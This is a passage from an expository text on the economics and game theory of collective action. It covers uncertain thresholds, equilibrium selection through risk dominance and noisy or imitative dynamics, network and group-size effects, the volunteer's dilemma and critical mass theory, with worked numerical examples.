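If k players contribute, the expected benefit is the value of the good multiplied by the probability that the threshold is k or lower. The kth contribution adds the value multiplied by the probability that the threshold is exactly k. Players who care about expected payoffs treat this product as the marginal return, so their beliefs about the threshold determine the curvature of the expected benefit.

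Every row of the five-player example can represent a good worth 25 with an uncertain threshold. The concave row describes players who think the threshold is probably low, with chances of 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent for thresholds of one to five. The convex row describes players who think it is probably high. The linear row describes players who have no idea where it is and give each threshold a 20 per cent chance.

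McBride's test for a pure equilibrium requires the last contributor's chance of being pivotal to be at least the cost divided by the value, and the next player's chance to be no higher than this ratio. The table applies the test to three sets of beliefs with the same average threshold, at a cost of 6.

| Equally likely thresholds | Chance of each | Contributors if the good is worth 15 | If worth 25 | If worth 40 |
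|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 100% | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 33% | 0 | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At a value of 25, players need at least a 24 per cent chance of being pivotal to contribute. If the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, that chance is 33 per cent, so a cooperative equilibrium survives, with four contributors instead of three. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of the five numbers, the chance is only 20 per cent, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. The group then gets nothing, although each player would have 19 if all five contributed.

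If the good is worth 40, the widest spread has the opposite effect. A 20 per cent chance of being decisive is now enough to justify contributing, so everyone contributes regardless of what the others do. The start-up problem also disappears, because the first contribution might be sufficient on its own. McBride proves that this dependence on value holds for a broad class of beliefs. More uncertainty makes high thresholds more likely, which gives additional players a reason to contribute, but it also lowers the chance that any particular contribution is decisive. The first effect outweighs the second when the good is valuable enough, but the reverse can happen when it is not.

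Uncertainty also brings back ordinary underprovision. If the S-shaped row is read as beliefs, the fourth contribution has a 16 per cent chance of being decisive. The fourth player would need a chance of 24 per cent to contribute, although a fifth of that would be enough to make the contribution worthwhile for the group as a whole. So only three players contribute, and the good is not provided 24 per cent of the time.

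Randomising can sometimes do better than fixed roles here. In an example from McBride, the chances that the good requires one, two, three, four or five contributors are 54, 13, 12, 11 and 10 per cent, and a player contributes only if the chance of being pivotal is at least 14 per cent. In the pure equilibrium, one player contributes and a second declines, because the second contribution would have only a 13 per cent chance of being pivotal. In the stable mixed equilibrium, each player contributes about half the time. The chance of getting the good rises from 54 to about 71 per cent, and total welfare is about a quarter higher despite the cost of the extra contributions.

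Nitzan and Romano (1990) published the first theoretical study of the question, *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*. In their model, people can give any amount of money. The best equilibria are efficient when everyone knows the cost of the good. Nitzan and Romano showed that when the cost is uncertain, there are often only equilibria that provide too little. This always happens if there is enough uncertainty, and for some distributions of the cost it happens with any amount of uncertainty.

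Even slight uncertainty about the cost of a public good can make contributors stop short of the best total for the group. Suppose a village well will cost between 990 and 1,010, with costs near 1,000 the most likely and the probability falling in a straight line to zero at either end. Five villagers each value the well at 300. Near the top of the range, another unit of money hardly raises the chance of success, so the villagers stop at a total of about 1,009.67, although about 1,009.93 would be best for the group. They would still stop short if the range were much narrower. The loss is trivial here, because the chance of failure at their total is only about 1 in 1,800, but it becomes serious when the uncertainty is wide. If the cost were equally likely to be anything across a range of 400, each extra unit would raise the chance of success by 1/400. That is worth only 0.75 to each villager,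 so none would give anything, although the group as a whole would gain 3.75 from each unit given.

McBride argues that when people can give any amount, they will keep giving until the good is certain to be provided, if they can afford to. This conflicts with Nitzan and Romano's result, and the argument seems to rest on a mistaken assumption that a very small contribution costs almost nothing but still has a substantial chance of being decisive. Halving a small contribution roughly halves that chance as well as the cost.

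Uncertainty about the cost can also make the outcome easier to predict. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, study fundraising in which people know only their own valuations and get their money back if contributions don't cover the cost. Such games usually have many equilibria when the cost is known. There is only one when the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero up to at least the sum of the highest possible valuations. Each person then offers half the amount by which their valuation exceeds the total they expect from others, or nothing if their valuation is lower than that total. People offer less when they expect more from others because larger gifts from others make it more likely that the good goes ahead and they have to pay.

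Suppose two neighbours each value a shared well at anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The well may cost anything from 0 to 200. Each neighbour expects the other to give about 17. A neighbour who values the well at less than that gives nothing, and one who values it at 100 gives about 41. They get the well 17 per cent of the time, but its combined value to them exceeds its cost 50 per cent of the time.

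## Which equilibrium a group reaches

In the convex row of the five-player example, zero contribution and full contribution are both equilibria. Each player gets 0 in the first and 19 in the second, but the higher payoff doesn't guarantee that the group will reach full contribution. An equilibrium only explains why a group stays where it is. Predicting which equilibrium it will reach takes a further assumption, either about what the players expect of one another or about how they change their behaviour over time.

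### Risk dominance

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. *Payoff dominance* favours the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which is full contribution in the convex row. *Risk dominance* favours the choice that is safer for a player who does not know what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the safer choice is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice.

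In a stag hunt, a shared stag might be worth 10 to each hunter and a hare 4. A hunter whose partner goes for the stag half the time gets 5 on average by doing the same, which is more than a hare is worth, so hunting the stag is risk dominant. If a hare were worth 6, hunting hares would be risk dominant, although both hunters would still prefer to share a stag.

Myatt and Wallace give the corresponding condition for a group of n players. Full contribution is risk dominant if

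b(n) ≥ nc,

so one person's benefit must cover everybody's costs together. In the convex row, the benefit is 25 and the costs add up to 30, which makes zero contribution the safer equilibrium. The same answer comes from imagining a player who has no idea how many others will contribute and treats every number from none to four as equally likely. That player expects a marginal return of (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9)/5 = 5, which is less than the cost of 6.

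A perfectly rational player might also choose the safer option. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that when players of a two-by-two game lack common knowledge of the payoffs, they almost always play the risk-dominant equilibrium.

### Noisy best responses

Myatt and Wallace's main result does not depend on what players believe at the start. They assume that people play the game over and over, and that one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders. The player usually picks the better option but sometimes makes a mistake, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If contributing would bring a private gain of g, the player contributes with probability

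exp(λg) / (1 + exp(λg)).

The number λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose each option with equal probability, and when λ is very large they almost always choose a best response.

Because of the mistakes, the group never settles permanently on one combination of choices, but the share of time it spends at each combination settles to a value proportional to exp(λP), where P is the potential function from the existence proof, one person's benefit minus everybody's costs. If two combinations differ in only one player's choice, then when that player reconsiders, the odds of choosing one over the other are exp(λ × the difference in P). In the long run, the group must move between the two equally often in each direction, so the time it spends at them must be in the same ratio. The formula also holds for combinations that differ in several players' choices, because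 the differences in P add up to the same total along any chain of switches between them.

As mistakes become rare, the group spends nearly all its time where P is highest. The table applies this to the five-player example.

| Returns | Contributors in equilibrium at a cost of 6 | Contributors in the long run | Highest cost at which an equilibrium has contributors | Highest cost at which they win in the long run |
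|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Concave | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Convex | 0 or 5 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| S-shaped | 0 or 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.33 |
| Step | 0 or 3 | 3 | 25 | 8.33 |

An equilibrium can have contributors only if the cost of contributing is no higher than the highest marginal return. Contributors can prevail in the long run only if the cost is below the highest *average* return per contribution, b(k)/k. Under concave returns, the first contribution has both the highest marginal return and the highest average return, so the two limits are the same. Under convex returns, the average is highest when all five members contribute, at 25/5 = 5.

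This removes much of the apparent advantage of convex returns. At costs between 5 and 9, full contribution is an equilibrium with convex returns but not with linear returns, yet the group ends up with no contributors in either case. Below 5, it ends up with full contribution in both. With concave returns, the group keeps at least one contributor up to a cost of 9.

In the S-shaped group, the potential P is only slightly higher with three contributors than with none, at 1 against 0. With noticeable noise, three contributors have a larger advantage than this difference suggests, because there are ten ways to choose three contributors out of five and only one way to have none. At λ = 1, a player who would lose 3 by contributing still does so about once in 21 decisions. The S-shaped group then has three contributors 86 per cent of the time and none 3 per cent of the time. The convex group has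 no contributors about 96 per cent of the time. The concave group has two contributors 64 per cent of the time, and usually one or three otherwise. All ten possible pairs have the same potential, so the contributors keep changing and the burden evens out over a long period.

These predictions require players to reconsider one at a time. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) points out that under other rules for who reconsiders when, the long-run outcome need not be an equilibrium, even in a game with a potential function. Suppose all five players in the concave row always reconsider together. Starting from exactly two contributors, a single mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 1 is enough to make the group start alternating between everyone contributing and no one contributing. Returning to exactly two contributors takes several mistakes,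 most of them with larger payoff losses, so when mistakes are rare the group spends nearly all its time alternating.

Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that groups settle on the equilibrium with the highest potential. In a two-player weakest-link game, each player receives the lower of the two efforts, minus c for each unit of their own effort. Any common effort is an equilibrium if c is between 0 and 1. The potential at a common effort of e is e(1 − 2c), so players should settle on the highest effort when c is below one half and the lowest when it is above. Holt and Goeree, in *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*, raised the cost of effort in coordination games without changing the set of equilibria. Theories in which players only imitate or best-respond predicted no change, but effort fell. Average behaviour in the last rounds fitted a model in which play maximises a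 noisy version of the potential.

### Imitation in a large population

Biologists usually start from a different picture, in which a large population repeatedly splits into random groups and successful behaviour spreads, through either reproduction or imitation. The *replicator equation* describes how the share of contributors, x, changes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Here f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of contributors and free-riders. Contributors become more common when f_C is greater than f_D. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare, because there are then few people to copy or few left to convert.

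With random groups, the payoff difference f_C − f_D equals the expected private gain from contributing. For the convex row this is 8x − 5, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(8x − 5).

The share of contributors, x, stays constant at 0, 5/8 and 1. If 65 per cent contribute at the start, the share climbs to 100 per cent, but if 60 per cent do, it falls to zero. An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the range of starting points that lead to it. The basin for zero contribution therefore covers 62.5 per cent of possible starting points, and the basin for full contribution covers the rest.

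A population's history matters much less under concave returns, where any mixture of contributors and free-riders moves to 37.5 per cent contributors. Suppose three populations each start with 30 per cent contributors. Under concave returns the share rises to 37.5 per cent, under S-shaped returns it starts above the tipping point and rises to about 60 per cent, and under convex returns it collapses.

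Contributors can do better on average across the population even though free-riders finish 6 ahead in every mixed group. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the overall average. When 75 per cent of the convex population contributes, contributors average 10.75 and free-riders 9.75. Free-riders average less because their groups have fewer contributors, partly because they do not contribute themselves.

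If the whole population plays as a single group, the paradox disappears, so contributions tend to die out under imitation whatever the return function. Five isolated people with concave returns would therefore end up with two contributors if they respond to their own incentives, but none if they copy whoever is doing best.

In the convex row, the boundary between the basins is at (c − 1)/8, where c is the cost of contributing. The boundary is at one half when the cost is 5, and below that cost full contribution has both the larger basin and the highest potential. The two approaches agree here because marginal returns rise in equal steps. They can disagree if the good is worth 25 but requires all five contributions. At a cost of 4 each, full contribution has the highest potential, because 25 is more than the total cost of 20. But the population reaches full contribution only if more than 63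 per cent contribute at the start, so zero contribution has the larger basin.

### Synergy and discounting

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, put all the simple curvatures into one model with a single parameter, w. The first contribution creates a total benefit of B, so each of the n players receives B/n. Every further contribution is worth w times the one before, which makes the marginal returns

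B/n, wB/n, w²B/n, and so on.

Returns are concave if w is less than 1 (discounting), linear if w equals 1, and convex if w is greater than 1 (synergy). The outcome depends on how the cost compares with the first and last marginal returns. The table gives examples with five players and a cost of 6.

| w | Marginal returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4, 3, 2.3, 1.7, 1.3 | Nobody contributes |
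| 0.75 | 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8, 2.8 | 39% contribute |
| 0.75 | 20, 15, 11.3, 8.4, 6.3 | Everybody contributes |
| 1.5 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8, 10.1 | Everybody contributes if more than 63% do so at the start, otherwise nobody |

These are the four regimes of the model, and the first three examples differ only in how valuable the good is. In the first, the cost exceeds both the first and the last marginal return, and in the third it is below both. A stable mixture requires a cost below the first return and above the last, so it occurs only with discounting. Two stable outcomes require the reverse, which occurs only with synergy. In either case the balance point is at

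x* = [1 − (cn/B)^(1/(n − 1))] / (1 − w).

The model never has more than one balance point between zero and full contribution, so it cannot produce an S-shaped pattern by itself. Hauert and colleagues show that it can if free-riders compete with each other. Suppose three players face a cost of 6 and marginal returns of 5.5, 4.95 and 4.46, so normally nobody contributes. If each additional free-rider halves what a free-rider gets from the good, the private gain from contributing becomes −0.5 when neither of the others contributes, +1.7 when one does and −1.5 when both do. The population then has a tipping point at 14 per cent contributors and a stable mixture at 67 per cent, even though returns to contributions are still diminishing.

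### A multiplier that depends on the number of contributors

Hauert and McAvoy start from the usual laboratory game, in which a multiplier increases the common pot, and let the multiplier change in equal steps from r₁ with one contributor to rₙ when everyone contributes. A player is indifferent about contributing when the number of other contributors equals

k* = (n − 1)(n − r₁) / [2(rₙ − r₁)].

If the multiplier rises, contributing pays when more than k* others contribute. If it falls, contributing pays when fewer do.

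For example, suppose the multiplier for five players rises steadily from 2 with one contributor to 6 with five. The pot is then worth 2c, 6c, 12c, 20c or 30c, and successive contributions add 0.4c, 0.8c, 1.2c, 1.6c and 2c to each player's share. A player therefore gains by contributing only when at least two others do. This agrees with the formula, which gives k* = 4 × 3/(2 × 4) = 1.5. In a large population, the boundary between the basins is at k*/(n − 1), or 37.5 per cent contributors.

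The concave and convex rows of the five-player example both fit this model. The threshold is 1.5 in the concave row, so a player gains by contributing when at most one other player does. It is 2.5 in the convex row, where a player gains by contributing only when at least three others do.

In a finite population, a single contributor's behaviour can spread to everyone by chance, even when this is unlikely. Hauert and McAvoy calculate how often this happens when payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom. In a large population with a rising multiplier, a lone contributor is more likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no influence, provided the boundary is below one third. When new behaviour appears only rarely, the population spends more time at full contribution than at zero if the boundary is below one half. With the boundary at 37.5 per cent, a lone contributor is less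 likely to take over than it would be if payoffs had no influence, but a lone free-rider among contributors is even less likely to take over, so the population spends most of its time cooperating.

The second condition is the same as rₙ > n. Each player receives rₙc when everyone contributes, so one person's benefit must exceed everyone's combined cost, nc. Imitation with rare mutations therefore leads to the same test as Myatt and Wallace's noisy best responses.

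### When people interact with their neighbours

Most people deal repeatedly with the same few groups instead of meeting random strangers. Researchers represent this with a *hypergraph*, a network whose links can join more than two individuals. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each individual belongs to d groups of equal size and occasionally copies a member of one of them. Members with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. As a result, contributors are, on average, surrounded by more contributors than free-riders are, which gives contributing an advantage that it lacks in a mixed population.

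With linear returns and groups of three, a lone contributor is more likely to take over a large mixed population than it would be by chance alone if a contribution creates a total benefit of more than 3c, where c is the cost of contributing. If each individual belongs to only two groups, the benefit only has to exceed 2c. With convex returns, where each further contribution adds 1.5 times as much as the one before (w = 1.5), the same change lowers the benefit required from the first contribution from about 2.18c to 1.32c. The reduction is smaller when individuals belong to more groups.

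Calculating a lone contributor's chances of spreading gives a single threshold benefit, whether the population is mixed or on a network. Sheng and colleagues instead credit network structure, which they say picks out one sharp threshold from the range of benefits in which a mixed population has two equilibria. The network does lower the threshold. Conformity raises it again, because people who prefer to copy the majority of their group rarely copy a lone contributor.

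How much the network helps also depends on how people copy. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), individuals compare their payoff with that of one randomly chosen group member and tend to copy that member if the member's payoff is higher. When everyone belongs to the same number of groups, the results stay close to those for a mixed population. Cooperation does better when a few individuals, called hubs, belong to very many groups. When 5 per cent of the population contributed at the start, the population reached full contribution at much lower benefits if those contributors were hubs than if they were the least connected individuals. Starting with the least connected individuals required higher benefits than in a mixed population.

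Llabrés and colleagues also let people play two kinds of game at once, one in pairs with concave returns and one in groups of three with convex returns. Contributing can then give a higher payoff than not contributing when contributors are rare or very common, but not in between. A mixture of contributors and non-contributors can therefore be stable, and so can full contribution. A population may stay at the mixture even though full cooperation would also last if the population reached it.

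### How long is the long run?

Myatt and Wallace concede that when mistakes are very rare, a group may take so long to move between equilibria that its starting point matters more than the potential. Suppose, for example, that the cost in the convex row falls to 4. Full contribution now has the highest potential, but a group that starts with no contributors must get past a first contribution that loses 3 and a second that loses 1. If players make a mistake that loses 3 about once in 21 decisions, the group takes about 80 individual decisions on average to reach full contribution, and in the long run it spends 96 per cent of its time there. If they make that mistake once in about 8,100 decisions, reaching full contribution takes about 81,000 decisions, or more than 1,300 years for five neighbours who each reconsider once a month.

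The example also suggests why the objection is not always decisive, since a moderate amount of noise gave a fairly sharp prediction that came true quickly. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, prove a similar result for large mixed populations when the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. Earlier work had shown that convergence is fast when people interact in small, close-knit groups.

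Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability ...*, also finds that change is faster when it can go through a series of intermediate equilibria. Households building a sea wall, for example, can stop at one foot and later raise it to two. Identical players with convex returns and a fixed cost have no intermediate equilibrium between nobody contributing and everybody contributing.

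### Promises, leaders and concern for others

None of these models lets the players talk to each other, which is the most obvious way to escape a bad equilibrium. If the five players in the convex row agree to contribute and believe each other, nobody gains by breaking the agreement, since a player who did would get 16 instead of 19. But a player who intends to free-ride also wants the others to contribute, and so has good reason to make the same promise. Talk will therefore work best among people who already have some reason to trust each other.

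A leader can do more by contributing first and visibly sticking to it. When each contribution costs 6 and one player has committed, the other four face marginal returns of 3, 5, 7 and 9. These add up to 24, the same as their combined cost, so full contribution by the rest now has the same potential as none. With two players committed, the other three returns add up to 21 and the costs to 18, so full contribution has the higher potential. The two leaders each lose 2 if nobody follows and gain 19 if everybody does.

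Even slight concern for others can change the result. If each player values a gain to another player at a fraction α of a gain to themselves, the benefit is multiplied by 1 + 4α in the potential. Full contribution then wins if 25(1 + 4α) is more than 30, that is, if α is above 5 per cent.

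## Group size and differences between members

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". He meant that a larger group falls further short of the best amount of a collective good and is less likely to provide any of it.

Larger groups can fall further short of the highest possible payoff without contributing less in total. In the earlier square-root example, groups of any size give the same total, but two players obtain 75 per cent of the highest possible payoff, five obtain 36 per cent and ten obtain 19 per cent.

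### The volunteer's dilemma

A larger group may also provide less if nobody knows who will act. In the most sharply concave case, one person's effort is enough for everybody. Diekmann (1985) analysed this case in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and connected it with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave helping to each other.

Suppose that the good is worth 1 to each of n players and that acting costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. There are pure equilibria in which exactly one player acts, however large the group. But if the players cannot settle who that is, each may wait with the same probability, y. Acting gives a player 1 − c for certain. Waiting gives 1, unless all the others wait too. A player is indifferent when

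1 − yⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − c,

so y = c^(1/(n − 1)). The probability that nobody acts is yⁿ, which equals

c^(n/(n − 1)).

If c is 0.5, the probability that nobody acts is 0.25 with two players, 0.42 with five and 0.46 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the group grows. Each player's chance of acting falls from 50 per cent to 16 and then 7 per cent, which more than offsets the larger number of players. Each player's expected payoff is 1 − c at every group size, the same as from always acting.

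The probability of failure never exceeds c. If the burden of making a phone call is 1 per cent of what the call is worth, the chance that nobody calls is at most 1 per cent, even in a huge group.

Experiments have generally found that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that provision falls as predicted. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, offers a possible reason. In his model, voters choose how hard to search for a political fact. The search may fail, but voters who find the fact share it with their contacts. With more contacts, more people search, but each searches less.

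Let h be the chance that a little more effort succeeds after the search has failed so far, divided by the cost of that effort. In equilibrium, h × the chance that a voter never learns the fact × its value to that voter equals 1. An easy fact tends to turn up early, so h is higher at low effort. When everyone searches less, h rises, and the chance of never learning the fact must fall to keep the product at 1. For a hard fact, h is lower at low effort, so the chance of never learning it rises when everyone searches less. Members of a larger network may therefore be more likely to learn how a politician voted but less likely to learn whether the politician is corrupt.

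*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that players dislike uncertain odds. Provision may then fall as a small group grows, but larger groups always provide the good because some members always volunteer.

### Higher thresholds

Nöldeke and Peña study goods that need more than one contributor but fewer than the whole group. When there are two mixed equilibria, they follow the better one, which is also the stable one. They prove that if the group grows and the threshold stays the same, each player's chance of contributing, the chance that the good is provided and the expected payoff all fall. The table applies this result to the step row of the five-player example, in which the good is worth 25 and needs three contributors, and each contribution costs 6.

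| Group size | 5 | 10 | 20 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a player contributes | 72% | 33% | 15% | near 0 |
| Average number of contributors | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Chance of getting the good | 87% | 69% | 60% | 52% |
| Expected payoff | 17.3 | 15.2 | 14.2 | 13.1 |

With a threshold of three, the average number of contributors eventually rises with group size if contributing costs less than about 10 per cent of what the good is worth to a player. In that case, very large groups contribute more in total as they grow but get the good less often. If the cost is high, cooperation can end abruptly as groups grow. At a cost of 8, for example, only groups of up to seven have a cooperative mixed equilibrium.

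These results depend on players randomising and knowing each other's payoffs. If three people know that they are the contributors, the number of others who benefit makes no difference to them. Nöldeke and Peña also cite a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which players know only their own costs and benefits, and expected payoffs rise with group size.

The threshold may also grow with the group. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) fixes the number of people who can safely shirk instead of the number who must contribute. One of its examples is a hacker who attacks an organisation only if enough employees have ignored its security instructions. Suppose two people can shirk safely, with the same cost and value as in the table. In groups of five, 72 per cent of people contribute in the stable mixture, and the population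 reaches it if more than 28 per cent contribute at the start. In groups of twenty, 93 per cent contribute in the stable mixture, but more than 85 per cent must contribute at the start. Larger groups therefore contribute at a higher rate if they cooperate, but cooperation is much harder to start. Their expected payoff in the stable mixture is also lower.

### When a larger group finds it easier to start

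Whether a larger group helps cooperation depends on whether returns are diminishing or increasing. In *Group size effects in social evolution* (2018), Peña and Nöldeke assume that payoffs do not depend directly on group size, so a given number of contributors brings each person the same benefit in any group. They find that the share of contributors is then lower in larger groups, both at stable mixtures and at tipping points. The lower stable mixture means less cooperation under diminishing returns, but the lower tipping point makes cooperation easier to start under increasing returns.

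In the concave row, the stable share of contributors is 1/2 in groups of four and 3/8 in groups of five. If each further contribution in the convex row keeps adding 2 more than the one before, groups of three never cooperate, because even the third contribution returns only 5 to a contributor who pays 6. Groups of four can cooperate, but only if more than 83 per cent of the population contributes at the start. This tipping point falls to 62.5 per cent for groups of five and 28 per cent for groups of ten. From seven members on, full contribution also has the highest potential, because one player's benefit, n², is then greater than everybody's costs, 6n. Returns cannot keep rising forever, but over this range larger groups cooperate more easily, which is the opposite of Olson's prediction.

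Relatives have another reason to contribute in a larger group, because more of their kin benefit. In the 2014 paper *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, the marginal return to each individual effectively counts 1 + κ(n − 1) times, where κ measures relatedness and n is group size. This factor grows with n if relatedness stays the same, but larger groups may well contain more distant relatives.

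### Goods that cost more when more people share them

The analysis so far has assumed that a contribution helps each member as much in a large group as in a small one, a property economists call *jointness of supply*. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), Oliver and Marwell argue that Olson's claim is clearly right only for goods that lack this property.

They imagine a university department whose members buy shared computer terminals out of their research grants. If half the members want to work at any time, a department of ten needs five terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. A $500 terminal meets a fifth of the need in the small department but only a fiftieth in the large one. A buyer would therefore have to value full access at $2,500 in the small department and $25,000 in the large one. (Oliver and Marwell give figures twice as high, because they count one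 terminal as a tenth and a hundredth of what the departments need.)

Convex returns can offset this dilution. In the model of synergy by Hauert and colleagues, each contribution creates w times as much total benefit as the one before, and all n members share it. Each member's share of the benefit from the last contribution is therefore proportional to wⁿ⁻¹/n. If w is 1.2, this share falls as the group grows to five, stays the same at six and then rises. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which medium-sized groups inhibit cooperation and large ones promote it.

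Many political goods have almost complete jointness of supply, meaning that their cost hardly depends on how many people benefit. Lobbying for a tax loophole, for example, may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. Oliver and Marwell argue that larger groups are more likely to get such goods, because they are more likely to include somebody able and willing to pay for them. Their example is the fee for connecting a computer centre to BITNET, an early academic network. If one user in 100 is willing and able to pay the whole fee, a centre with ten users has about a 10 per cent chance of being connected. With 100 users the chance is about 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost 100 per cent.

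A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Suppose users are willing to give an average of $5 each towards a $125 software package. If they are all alike, 25 must contribute. Oliver and Marwell calculate that if a few would give much more than the average, the 15 most generous users can pay for it in a group of 100, the top nine in a group of 1,000 and the top seven in a group of 10,000. They argue that seven people are easier to organise than 25, if they can find each other.

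This argument assumes that the amount each person will give does not depend on what they expect from others. In a centre with ten willing payers, each might wait for another to pay, and the volunteer's dilemma returns. Oliver and Marwell reply that somebody nearly always reports a power cut, even though many people assume that a neighbour has already called. Diekmann's game suggests that they are right about phone calls, which take very little effort compared with the benefit, but that their reply does not extend to a network fee that is barely worth paying.

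Oliver and Marwell also cite studies from around 1970 in which the size of the black population was the best predictor of riots in American cities, and the size of the student body was the best predictor of campus protests. These findings fit their argument, but they are weak evidence about how willing individuals are to take part. A university with ten times as many students would probably have more protests even if each student were no more inclined to protest.

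### Competing groups and rising costs

*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) shows that a larger group can be more effective even when its members must divide the prize. In the model, several groups compete, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Whether the larger group is more effective depends on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome to the person making it.

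Suppose the prize is a fixed sum of money, M, and an effort of a costs a member a^(1 + α). The marginal cost is then proportional to a^α. Each member of a group of N stands to win M/N, so members stop where a^α is proportional to 1/N. (This leaves out an adjustment for the group's existing chance of winning, which does not change the direction of the result.) The group's total effort, N × a, is therefore proportional to

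N^(1 − 1/α).

Total effort rises with group size if α is greater than 1, meaning that costs rise faster than the square of effort. A group of 40 beats a group of 10 in 61 per cent of contests if costs are proportional to the cube of effort, but in 39 per cent if they are proportional to effort to the power of 1.5.

A lower α is enough for larger groups to win more often if part of the prize is public, such as a new law that all members of the group enjoy in full. Esteban and Ray prove that larger groups win more often whenever α is greater than the private share of the prize, as valued by a member of the smaller group. If the prize is entirely public, any rise in marginal cost is enough.

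Time usually satisfies the condition better than money, because an extra hour becomes harder to spare as the day fills up. Esteban and Ray therefore expect poorer people, who mostly give time, to form large groups, and wealthy donors to form small lobbies. Even when larger groups win more often, their members have lower expected payoffs if the prize is entirely private, because each gets a smaller share.

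### Who contributes when interests differ

Members may also differ in how much they want the good. In the five-player example, we can multiply each player's benefits in the table by a number called the player's *interest*, so a player with an interest of 2 gets twice the usual benefit. A contribution costs 6, so the contributor recovers that cost only if their interest is at least 6 divided by the marginal return.

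| Minimum interest for the | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave returns | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Convex returns | 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Suppose that under concave returns the five players have interests of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1. The only pure equilibrium has the two players with the highest interests contributing, whereas any two could be the contributors when the players were identical. Each of these two gains by contributing if the other does, and none of the other three gains by making a third contribution.

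Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The term is a little misleading, since the player who values the good most still gets the highest payoff, 27.6, while the three free-riders get between 8 and 14.4. But differences in how much members value the good determine who contributes, and they give members a reason to hide how much they value it.

### Critical mass theory

Oliver and colleagues developed a theory of collective action from such differences. A *critical mass*, in their theory, is the small part of a group that makes large contributions while most members do little or nothing. Their main example is the threatened school, which $100,000 of legal work would certainly save.

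Homeowners decide in turn, and each knows how much the others have already given. An owner gives another dollar if the increase this brings in the chance of success, multiplied by the owner's interest (what they would lose from the closure), is more than a dollar. Each part of the return curve therefore has a minimum interest, as in the table, and only owners whose interest is above it will contribute there.

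Under concave returns, the minimum interest needed to contribute rises as contributions accumulate, so the order of decisions matters. If the five players decide in descending order of interest, those with interests of 2.1 and 1.3 contribute. The next player's interest of 0.9 is too low for the third contribution, so contributions stop at two. In the reverse order, the player with an interest of 0.5 refuses, but the other four contribute, which is the efficient number. Oliver and colleagues found the same effect in computer simulations of groups of 1,000, where having the most interested members decide first reduced total contributions by as much as 20 to 30 per cent.

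They doubted that people with little to gain would ever volunteer first, but pointed out that fundraisers can encourage them to. A keen donor who promises to match smaller gifts is in effect waiting for the others to give first.

The order effect also occurs only if contributors are short-sighted and cannot withdraw what they have given. If the five players look ahead, the three least interested refuse even when they decide first, because they know the two most interested will contribute anyway. Total contributions are then two in either order.

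When returns diminish very quickly, a group may have far more willing donors than it needs. In one example from Oliver and colleagues, the first $10,000 for a lawyer gives a 90 per cent chance of saving the school, and the next $10,000 adds only 2 percentage points. About 630 of the 1,000 owners stand to lose enough to help with the first sum, but none would help with the second. If each has $2,000 to spare, they could give $1.26 million towards the first $10,000, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Oliver and colleagues nevertheless expected such groups to succeed, because people value the good so much more than their contribution that they will risk giving unnecessarily. They also observed that neighbours and academics often solve the problem by taking turns at unpopular jobs.

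Under convex returns, the minimum interest in the good that makes contributing worthwhile is highest for the first contributor. Suppose five players have interests of 6.5, 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7. The player with an interest of 6.5 gains by contributing alone, which makes it worthwhile for the next player to join, and so on until all five contribute. If all five had the average interest of 2.3, nobody would start. The critical mass therefore leads others to contribute under convex returns, whereas under concave returns it provides the good for people who contribute nothing.

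Resources also matter more under convex returns. A player who can give one unit needs an interest of at least 6 to start alone, but one who can give four units needs only 1.5, because a large gift reaches the steep part of the curve. A rich person with a moderate interest may therefore start a campaign that a poorer, more interested person could not. Under concave returns, Oliver and colleagues found that spreading the same resources unequally did not change average contributions, which resembles Warr's neutrality theorem. But contributions doubled or tripled if the most interested people were also the richest.

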